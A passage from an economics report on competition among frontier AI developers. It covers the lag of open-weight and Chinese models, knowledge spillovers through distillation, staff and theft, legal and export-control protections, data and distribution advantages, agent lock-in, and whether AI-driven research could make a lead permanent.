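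This record supports the second interpretation. Customers can leave a developer within weeks if it falls behind, but they have mostly moved between a few firms that can all afford to keep releasing models. Anthropic's long lead may be partly specific to OpenRouter, where programming makes up half of the classified traffic.

### Does the race involve too much investment?

When new models quickly destroy the value of old ones, developers could be investing too much or too little. Part of what a developer earns from a better model is profit taken from rivals, which economists call business stealing. This encourages too much investment, because the developer gains that profit but the industry as a whole doesn't. Customers also gain more from the better model than they pay for it. The developer doesn't receive that extra benefit, which encourages too little investment.

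Zhang and colleagues compare the two effects, holding rivals' plans fixed. If developers set prices to maximise profit in their demand model, the comparison depends only on market shares:

business stealing ÷ customers' uncaptured gain = rivals' share ÷ (1 − own share).

With three equal developers at 27 percent each and 19 percent for the remaining options, this ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.73, or 0.74. Business stealing is smaller than the customers' gain, so developers invest too little. Counting both profits and customers' benefits, a small improvement in capability is worth 17 percent more than it is to the developer. The calculation excludes harm to anyone else, such as the victims of misuse.

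The conclusion that investment is too low follows largely from the model's assumptions. The "remaining options" are mainly free services and small models, which in the theory earn no profit that a developer could steal. As long as they have any customers, the ratio must be below 1 regardless of the data. The estimates of customers' sensitivity to price are a somewhat more independent check. They vary by a factor of about three, but all give ratios below 1, from 0.15 to 0.89.

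Each release changes what rivals do, so Zhang and colleagues also simulated a race between two developers that choose each month whether to release a new model. When a release costs 4 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases about 1.5 models a year. The best rate for developers and customers together is four a year, while a cartel maximising joint profit would release 1.3. For costs between 1 and 3 percent, the simulation never settles into a stable pattern, because each developer keeps changing its plan in response to the other.

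## How much of a leader's knowledge reaches its rivals?

A frontier model loses its value mainly because rivals release better ones. Some of the knowledge behind those models comes from the leader, through its publications, its former staff or its models' outputs. Rivals work out the rest for themselves. Copying and independent discovery both shorten a lead, but only copying is a spillover. A developer can guard against copying with secrecy, contracts and lawsuits, but these don't stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently.

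### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose weights their developers don't release. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models trailed on this scale by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025.

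Their test is generous to the followers. For each day, they looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If its best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The gap in points suggests something similar. It averaged 8 points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the lag is about

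8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or seven months.

The table adds other measurements, some from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests.

| Who trails, and on what | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, ECI, since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
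| Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Open-weight models, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |

The private tests probably give the better estimate of the lag, since developers can prepare their models for public questions. Even the private tests may understate it, because leading developers do not always release their most capable models.

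Percentage gaps between models' scores can be misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. On the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Those scores are only 5 percent apart, but at 14 points a year, the 7.8-point difference is more than six months of progress.

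It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. On the ECI, it rose only slightly, from three to four months, and the average gap rose from about 7 points to 8. In hacking, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, still judged the open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

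Even if rivals lag by as long as before, they may now take more revenue from the leaders. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model, which caused great excitement in January 2025. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

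### Catching up without copying

Followers can catch up even if they learn nothing from the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that divide their investment between capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and gain by beating rivals in head-to-head comparisons. No developer in the model copies another, but the gaps still close if returns to investment diminish and each follower makes up at least a fixed fraction of its gap in every period.

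Whether diminishing returns help a follower catch up depends on how fast each developer's investment grows. Suppose capability is the logarithm of a developer's total investment, and that the leader has invested $20 billion and a follower $10 billion. The capability gap is ln(20/10), or 0.69. If each invests another $10 billion a year, after five years the totals are $70 billion and $60 billion and the gap is ln(70/60), or 0.15. But if both double their totals every year, the gap stays at 0.69. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, since spending on training has roughly tripled each year. In that case, diminishing returns help a follower only if its investment grows faster than the leader's.

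Raman and colleagues also examined ratings from LM Arena, the user-voted leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top-ranked model and the tenth shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. With a 100-point gap, users prefer the leader's answer about 64 percent of the time.

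Raman and colleagues also found that developers improve most where they are furthest behind. A gap 10 points larger is associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Either copying or diminishing returns would produce this pattern, and the researchers do not claim to have identified the cause. Ratings may also converge because users cannot tell two very good answers apart. The ECI, which relies on tests with right answers, shows no comparable narrowing.

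Data on computing power give a rough idea of how much followers gain from better methods, whoever invented them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0, and the difference is well within the margin of error. If Moonshot had closed the gap only by increasing its computing power at the rate of frontier models, 4.1-fold a year, it would have needed about 21 months. Better methods and data must therefore account for most of Moonshot's progress in catching up. Some of them were Moonshot's own and some came from elsewhere, but nobody outside the company knows the proportions.

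### Published research and open weights

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and every later developer could use it without paying. Developers have shared such research less often as its commercial value has grown. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index.

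An open-weight release gives rivals more than a research paper, because they can run, adapt and build on the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies took only six months to get close to the best open-weight models. Some had started building models only after DeepSeek's success.

Leading developers also learn from open releases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that firms with plenty of computing power can copy firms with little, especially those that publish their weights. DeepSeek, for example, has published methods that save computing power. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a developer with ten times the computing power keeps that advantage.

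Open models are also the easiest channel to close, because their owner decides whether to publish the weights. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights, though it said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has also shown signs of becoming less open. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

### Staff, and the knowledge that a thing can be done

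Researchers who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. They move both to and from the leading developers, but the leaders pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. After adjusting for the cost of living, it estimates that the American companies pay about double. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore probably spread know-how among the richest developers more than they help followers abroad.

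A follower also benefits from simply knowing that a rival has succeeded. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because other runners broke four minutes soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. A developer that knows a method works can fund the search for it without worrying that the search is hopeless. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several developers followed within months, some with several times less computing power.

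Copying ideas in this way still takes a lot of computing power. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) use far more of it on experiments than on final training runs. If they could use rivals' discoveries without further work, they would need few experiments. Training also takes time. If a run lasts three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a follower that matches a new model four months after its release had only one month to learn how the leader built it. The follower must already have been working on much of the same technology, or have heard about it before the release.

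### Distillation

Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation becomes a spillover when a rival does it without permission.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Narrow skills transfer best. For example, DeepSeek's R1 scored 97 percent on a mathematics test and 72 percent on a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek then trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen series on R1's answers, and the smallest still scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science. A follower also has to do some of the reasoning training on its own, by letting its model learn from trial and error.

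In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to TechInformed, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. Tom's Hardware reports a later accusation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges between April and June.

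These figures come from a competitor, and they count exchanges, not how much the resulting models improved. But they are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion can be enough to distil a model like R1. If the figures are right, DeepSeek took very little from Claude, so large-scale copying of Anthropic's models doesn't explain its success, though it may have used other developers' models.

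### Theft

Stealing the weights avoids the losses of distillation, but there is little public evidence on theft, and successful thefts may never become public. In 2023, someone with access to Meta's first Llama model leaked it online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, but that model was well behind the frontier.

Thieves also target know-how. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with companies in China. The files concerned Google's AI chips and data centres. This information would help a rival train its own models for years, whereas a stolen model would be obsolete within months.

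### What the law protects

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predict in *Old Moats for New Models* that formal intellectual property and secrecy will not keep innovative firms out of the market for long. The gaps in each form of legal protection support this prediction.

Trade secret law in the United States forbids a rival to acquire secrets by improper means, such as theft or bribery, but allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. A developer can therefore sue a former employee who leaves with its files, but not a rival who reads about its new model and works out how to build one. In 2018, Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a claim over files on self-driving cars.

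Non-compete clauses would stop employees from taking know-how to rivals, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most of them. British courts may enforce a clause of reasonable length. Even a six-month delay would be quite valuable to an employer in an industry where followers trail the leader by four to seven months.

Terms of service are the main legal barrier to distillation. They are contracts, so they bind only customers who agreed to them. A developer will struggle to enforce them against a foreign company that used false names, so in practice the developer's remedy is to close the company's accounts.

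Copyright may not protect a model's weights either. American law requires a human author, and no person chooses the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A developer could argue that its staff chose the design and the data, so the legal status of weights is uncertain. A model's answers raise the same problem, so a rival that trains on them may not infringe any copyright the developer holds.

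The US government briefly tried to protect weights through export controls. A January 2025 rule required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, which is more than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. In May 2025, the government said it would not enforce new requirements in the wider rule that contained these controls.

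### The restrictions of 2026

The law does little to stop distillation, so developers have turned to technical safeguards, and there are signs that these work. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said this was partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. Although this is one person's account of one model, it is some of the best evidence that copying speeds up a follower, because the safeguards would not have delayed a developer that relied only on its own discoveries.

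The US government has meanwhile made it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power. They had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the US agency that administers export controls, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments. In January, however, BIS had relaxed its review of some chip exports to China.

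Chips are easier to withhold than knowledge, and a follower that knows exactly how to build a model still needs chips to train it. Restrictions on chips and on distillation also reinforce each other. If distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs to a third, a follower that can no longer distill needs three times as many chips, while chips are also harder to rent.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. With a release every six months, a developer's newest model is three months old on average, and with one every twelve, it is six months old, so the change alone would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. On OpenRouter, a developer that slips by that much loses about half of its market share.

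Followers can respond by using their chips better. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), but the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If American restrictions push Chinese developers to make more discoveries like this, those developers will rely less on spillovers from the leaders and may produce more spillovers of their own.

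### Does wider deployment make imitation easier?

Crouzet and colleagues' theory predicts that an owner loses more of its returns to imitators as it uses an asset in more places. MiniMax's behaviour suggests how this could happen in AI. TechInformed reports that when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax could begin copying the model as soon as ordinary customers could use it.

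Distillation fits the details of the theory less well. In the formula, the owner leaks a little more knowledge with each market it enters. With distillation, a follower needs only a limited number of the model's answers, so most of the leakage happens as soon as outsiders can buy them, and later customers add much less. If the owner keeps the same fraction of the value however widely it sells, it has no reason to stop expanding until it runs out of chips.

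A developer's main choice is therefore whether to release a model widely, only to customers it trusts, or not at all. Holding a model back sacrifices market share because models become outdated so fast. At a decline of 3.2 log points a year, a version released three months late starts with about 45 percent of the market share it could have had. Wide deployment may still help imitators somewhat, since fraudulent accounts are harder to find among millions of customers than among a few hundred.

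### Do spillovers preserve competition or discourage investment?

Spillovers have kept many developers close to the frontier, but there is little sign that they help anyone overtake the leaders. Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. A developer can copy only what already exists, so to move ahead it needs discoveries of its own or more computing power than its rivals. Spillovers matter more for prices, because a customer who can wait half a year has a cheaper alternative.

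Azoulay and colleagues thought that open models might depend on a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken competitors, and they had Meta in mind. Meta has since become less open, and Chinese developers have taken over much of that role, so restrictions aimed at China also weaken one of the main sources of competition for American developers.

Against this, a developer that expects others to copy its model has less reason to pay for it. How much less depends on how much the model earns before the copies arrive. With a decline of 3.2 log points a year in a market of constant size, the share of its lifetime revenue that a version has earned after t years is

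1 − e^(−3.2t).

A model version would have earned 66 percent of its total revenue after four months and 85 percent after seven. If the market grows as fast as the largest developers' revenue, more of the money comes later, and those shares fall to 31 to 40 percent and 48 to 59 percent. Both calculations overstate how much a lead protects a developer, because imitators cause part of the version's decline. Without them, the version would have earned more in total, so the shares earned in the early months would be smaller.

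So far, leakage has not stopped investment from growing. Spending on training roughly tripled each year while followers stayed only months behind. Developers might have spent even more with better protection. Leakage has more clearly changed what they share. They now disclose less about their models, and some have stopped publishing weights. Followers still do their own research, as the experiments at MiniMax and Z.AI show.

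If the 2026 restrictions lengthen the typical lag from four months to seven, the leaders will earn noticeably more from each new model. Customers will pay for part of the increase, because they will have to wait three months longer for a cheap equivalent.

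## Do data, users and distribution protect the leader?

Rivals can get close to a leading model within months, but its developer may also have assets they cannot copy as quickly, such as private data, hundreds of millions of users or a place on every new phone. In 1986 the economist David Teece used the term complementary assets for what an innovator needs, besides the innovation itself, to make money from it. He explained that if the innovation is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever controls these assets, even if another firm did the inventing. Azoulay and colleagues give synthetic insulin as an example of how long such control can last. The formulation patents expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

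### A prediction from 2024

Azoulay and colleagues used Teece's theory to predict who would profit from generative AI. They expected knowledge to leak, as it had when Meta lost control of its first Llama model in 2023. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so good weights were evidently not enough to attract customers.

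Azoulay and colleagues listed six complementary assets: computing power for training, the capacity to serve customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and feedback from users. An asset protects its owner only if rivals cannot easily buy a substitute. They thought large technology companies would probably control the important ones. Newcomers would then have to build applications on those companies' models, much as app makers depend on Apple's and Google's phones. They also thought it possible that the decisive assets did not exist yet and that new firms would end up in control as a result.

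The market did become concentrated. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion by the French competition authority, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, with chatbots such as ChatGPT counted as agents. But OpenAI and Anthropic reached that position without owning a cloud, an operating system or a messaging service, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which own such assets, are not among the three. Azoulay and colleagues were therefore more accurate about how many firms would lead than about which ones.

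Several cloud companies rent out computing power, the most expensive of the six assets, so a developer with rich enough investors doesn't need to own any chips. The owners of the chips still benefit. OpenAI loses money while paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, which is roughly what Teece's theory would predict. Benchmarks have given the leaders little protection, since outsiders such as Epoch AI and LM Arena run many of the best-known ones. Data, feedback and distribution are more plausible barriers.

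### Does data keep rivals out?

*Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) distinguishes training data, which a developer uses to build a model, from input data, which the model needs for a particular answer. A company's sales records are input data when an employee asks a chatbot to summarise them. User feedback is a third kind of data, which exists only once people use the product. It includes ratings, corrections and whether a programmer keeps the code a model wrote.

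**Training data.** Every developer can collect text from the public web, so only private data can keep rivals out. Private data is becoming more important as developers run out of public text, and deals for it have reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025, *The Economics of AI Training Data*). That is too much for a small start-up, but not for a company like Anthropic, which spends at least $9 billion a year on computing for research.

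Abbott and Marar (2026) argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that data is not currently a barrier because data markets are thriving. Gans also thinks trade in data between firms is a key factor in whether market power lasts, but is less confident that firms will trade. A company may help a buyer replace it by selling its training data. The two arguments apply to different sellers. A newspaper can earn more by licensing its archive to every developer, unless one of them pays for exclusivity. Google has much less reason to let OpenAI train on its records of users' searches.

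More training data brings diminishing returns. In the formula from Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, ten times as much training text reduces the part of a model's error that depends on the amount of text by only about half. A developer with less data can also partly compensate with a larger model. Synthetic data, which models generate, is a good substitute in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is less useful for facts that no model knows yet. For those, developers can pay doctors, lawyers or engineers to write and grade examples, and rivals can hire the same people.

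Better AI could make private data more valuable. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) presents a model in which a firm with weak AI gains little from more raw data and may even be worse off. As AI improves in the model, the firms with the most data benefit most, which increases concentration. Access to processed data reduces concentration because it lets firms with less AI compete.

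Most **input data** belongs to customers. A law firm can give its files to Claude today and to Gemini tomorrow, so the files protect neither developer. Input data does protect a developer that also runs the service where the data is stored, as Google does with Gmail. Synthetic data can't replace input data, since an assistant needs the real calendar to know the time of a meeting. In the oligopoly models that Gans reviews, sharing input data changes how hard firms compete but not the number of firms.

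Only the developer whose product people use gets **user feedback** automatically. Rivals can hire people to rate answers, but paid raters may not behave like customers with real work to do. User feedback is therefore the most exclusive of the three, and it can also reinforce itself.

### When does feedback tip a market?

If feedback improves a product, a developer with more users gets a better product, which attracts more users. Whether one developer ends up with nearly all users depends on how much the extra feedback improves the product and how strongly customers respond to the improvement.

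The demand estimates that Zhang and colleagues made from OpenRouter data allow a rough calculation. Suppose two developers are equal except that one has twice as many users, and that each doubling of feedback makes a model d units more capable. Customers will then divide between the two in the ratio e^(2.74d) to 1. The leader's advantage grows only if this ratio is more than 2, so the market tips if

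d > ln 2 ÷ 2.74 = 0.25.

The frontier advances by about one unit a year, so for the leader to keep twice as much feedback as a rival, the extra feedback would have to add about three months of progress. If it adds only one month, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3 and keeps falling towards 1.

Customers who are less sensitive to capability make tipping less likely. If they are half as sensitive, doubling the feedback has to be worth six months for tipping to occur. Easy switching therefore helps a challenger with a better model, but it would also speed up tipping if feedback were valuable enough.

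The calculation leaves out two things that weaken the loop. Someone who uses both products gives feedback to both developers. Feedback also goes out of date, because corrections to an old model's mistakes help little once a new model stops making them. Azoulay and colleagues thought it too early to say whether training on human feedback would favour the firms with the most users.

Evidence since then suggests that the number of users matters less than one might expect. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land, far more than Claude. But by November, Anthropic's best model scored as well as OpenAI's. A loop may still operate in a single use such as programming, where Anthropic has the most corporate customers. Even there, rivals can get some of the same information without users by having a model write code and testing it.

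### What customers learn

A customer that builds a product on one model also learns how to instruct the model, where it fails and how to test it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* works out when this experience ties the customer to the model's developer.

At first, only the leading developer's model is available. The leader sets a fee per unit of use and decides how open to be, meaning how much it publishes that makes the model easier to adapt. The company then chooses how much work, Q, to put into adapting the model. More work makes the product better, so people use it more. Later, a newcomer offers a rival model at a low fee, and the company decides whether to switch.

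Two things affect that decision. Experience with the leader's model divides the cost of adapting its next version by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the company learns that is useful only for that family of models. Whatever the leader published also helps the company adapt the newcomer's model, and divides that cost by 1 + openness. The leader matches the newcomer's low fee in the second period, so the company stays if

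k × Q ≥ openness.

The table shows the leader's most profitable strategy, using the numbers behind one of the paper's charts. The company earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can take any value up to 1.5.

| Strategy | Learning (k) | First fee | First openness | Later supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Newcomer |
| Defend | 0.19–0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32–0.42 | Leader |
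| Dominate | 0.24–0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14–1.50 | Leader |

For example, when k is 0.2, a fully open leader that charges the high fee gets a Q of about 3.1, so kQ is 0.6, well below 1.5, and the company leaves. If the leader cuts openness to 0.33, Q falls to 1.7 and kQ falls to 0.33, equal to the openness level, so the company stays. When learning is stronger, the leader does better by charging little at first, so that the company uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience with it.

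A law requiring full openness could backfire when the leader would otherwise choose Dominate. In that case, the leader charges a low fee only because it expects to keep the customer. Full openness makes keeping the customer impossible, so the leader raises its fee and the customer adapts the model less at first. The paper calls this an "openness trap" if the early loss to society exceeds the later gain from a newcomer's model that is cheaper to adapt. At a k of 0.26, the law reduces adaptation by 42 percent in the first period and raises it by 4 percent in the second, and total welfare falls by about 3 percent.

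With these numbers, however, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. At lower values of k, the law either makes no difference or raises welfare. The trap can also disappear if the company's experience is useful with other models.

Much of that experience probably carries over, at least for software companies. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, and the code editor Cursor combines models from several developers. Most of the large companies in a16z's survey also used or were testing three or more model families. But Fradkin infers that developers still keep some customers and some power over prices, because models differ enough that a company may use one for coding and another for customer service.

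### Defaults and bundles

The Autorité de la concurrence considers entry fairly easy because a new firm can now build an AI agent on another company's model. Growth is harder, because the firm has to reach users who already have an assistant in the software they use. Google puts Gemini into Android, Microsoft puts Copilot into Office 365, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp.

The owner of a popular service can also keep rivals off it. Meta barred other companies' chatbots from WhatsApp's business interface in January 2026 and later replaced the ban with fees. In June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access while an investigation continued.

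Established companies with large profits from advertising or office software can also afford to give agents away more easily than start-ups can. An EY study cited in the French opinion, as reported by PPC Land, put the average cost of a complex, multi-step task at $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single response in 2023.

Even so, distribution has not been enough to win the market. Microsoft and Meta have some of the best distribution in the world, but they share the remaining 16 percent with everyone else. The figures, from the research firm Sensor Tower, may understate the two companies' position if they leave out people who use an assistant inside Word or WhatsApp. But OpenAI built the most popular chatbot without being the default on any major platform.

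Defaults should matter more as models become more alike. Suppose a default triples an assistant's share relative to its rivals'. By the OpenRouter estimates, that would offset a capability gap of ln 3 ÷ 2.74, or 0.4 units, which is nearly five months of progress. It would offset a larger gap among ordinary consumers if they notice capability differences less than programmers do. Since followers trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, a follower with excellent distribution could compete with a leader that has none. Spillovers may therefore weaken the developers of the best models while strengthening the companies that make phones, browsers and office software.

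Many businesses get AI models through marketplaces run by cloud companies, which offer models from several developers. A business with a long contract is tied to the cloud company but can still change models within the marketplace. Because the cloud company decides which models to offer and how prominently, the Autorité de la concurrence wants competition authorities to watch these marketplaces. The OECD also sees a risk that, as agents get deeper access to a company's computer systems, the company may prefer to buy the agent and its security software together. That would favour large firms that sell both and make leaving more expensive.

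### Will personal agents lock people in?

Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents that can act for consumers, such as by booking a holiday. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) writes that these companies want their agents to become a single point of access to shopping, news and public services, and warns that one or a few firms could dominate. He lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that surround the companies' assistants. Many of these supply the assistant with data or steer people towards the company's other services.

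An agent is harder to leave than a chatbot because it accumulates more data and permissions. It may store years of conversations and its user's airline preferences, and have permission to use an email account and a bank card. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that the stored history makes an agent more personal but also makes switching to another costly and difficult.

Developers have already made part of that move easy. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Google and Meta can import chat files from other services, and Claude can import a summary of what another chatbot remembers. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the process as simple for people who know where to look. A challenger has good reason to build import tools,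 because they bring in its rivals' customers.

These tools transfer the information an assistant has stored about its user, but not its connections to other services. Someone who moves from Gemini to Claude can take a description of their habits, but Google still decides how well Claude works with Gmail and Android. Portability therefore protects competition between OpenAI and Anthropic more than competition between either of them and Google. The French authority found that many people use several agents side by side, which limits lock-in, but that poor portability and interoperability still constrain these users.

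Nobody has yet published switching rates for personal agents, and early results in shopping are modest. Less than 5 percent of traffic to French shopping sites comes from AI agents, though the authority forecasts close to 25 percent by 2030. According to PPC Land, shoppers who could pay Walmart inside ChatGPT were a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to its website.

Lock-in also protects a leader less when the market is growing fast. Suppose a leader starts with every customer and never loses one, but a better rival wins 80 percent of new customers. If the market doubles every year, the leader's share falls to 60 percent after one year and 40 percent after two. If the market grows by 10 percent a year, the leader still has 86 percent after two years. Fast growth probably explains how OpenAI lost share among corporate buyers even though they rarely changed developers. Lock-in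 will protect a leader much better once most people have chosen an agent, because few new customers will be left.

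## Would AI that does AI research make a lead permanent?

So far, most of a frontier developer's research know-how has been in the heads of its employees, who can leave for a rival. If a model can do the same research, that know-how is in the model's weights instead, and the developer can treat it like any other software.

In Crouzet and colleagues' theory, AI that does AI research both raises non-rivalry and strengthens excludability. A researcher can work on only a few projects at once, but a developer can run copies of a model on every chip it owns. A model also can't leave for a rival, and if the developer keeps it for internal use, rivals can't train their own models on its answers. Both changes increase a firm's best span, ρ ÷ δ. If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and δ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the best span rises from 1 line to 4.5.

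If AI does AI research, the leader could pull away, because its better model does better research and so produces a still better model. A follower has only a weaker model to do its research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that fairly small differences in developers' technical skill could lead to large differences in their capability and power.

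### When does research speed itself up?

Let A be software efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model. In a standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995,

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β,

where R is research effort. The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. (This β is unrelated to the one in Sutton's theory.) The ratio r = λ ÷ β is the return to research. It gives the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort.

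While people do the research, research effort (R) grows only as fast as the developer can hire. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what happens once models do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. R then grows in proportion to software efficiency (A), and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes 12 months and λ is 1.

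| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Suppose a follower is always three months behind the leader on the same path. If r is 2, the gap in efficiency between them keeps growing, but if r is 0.5, it shrinks towards zero.

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both in log points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which puts r at 1, exactly on the dividing line. They also cite estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at frontier scale, to tenfold a year for the whole process. If effort still tripled every year, r would be 0.8 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. *Preparing for the Intelligence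 Explosion* (2025) gave roughly even odds that a software feedback loop would accelerate progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that experts disagree so much because the existing estimates rest on flawed data and models.

Models don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much a better model helps. On their figures, an increase in efficiency of one log point (about 2.7-fold) adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress then becomes self-sustaining if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least

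1 ÷ (r × 6.5) = 15 percent, when r is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each one-point improvement in Anthropic's models raised staff productivity by about 9 percent. Staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, so each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop of AI improving AI was strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. But if efficiency really grows tenfold a year, the threshold for a self-sustaining loop falls to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would exceed it.

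### Is compute for experiments a bottleneck?

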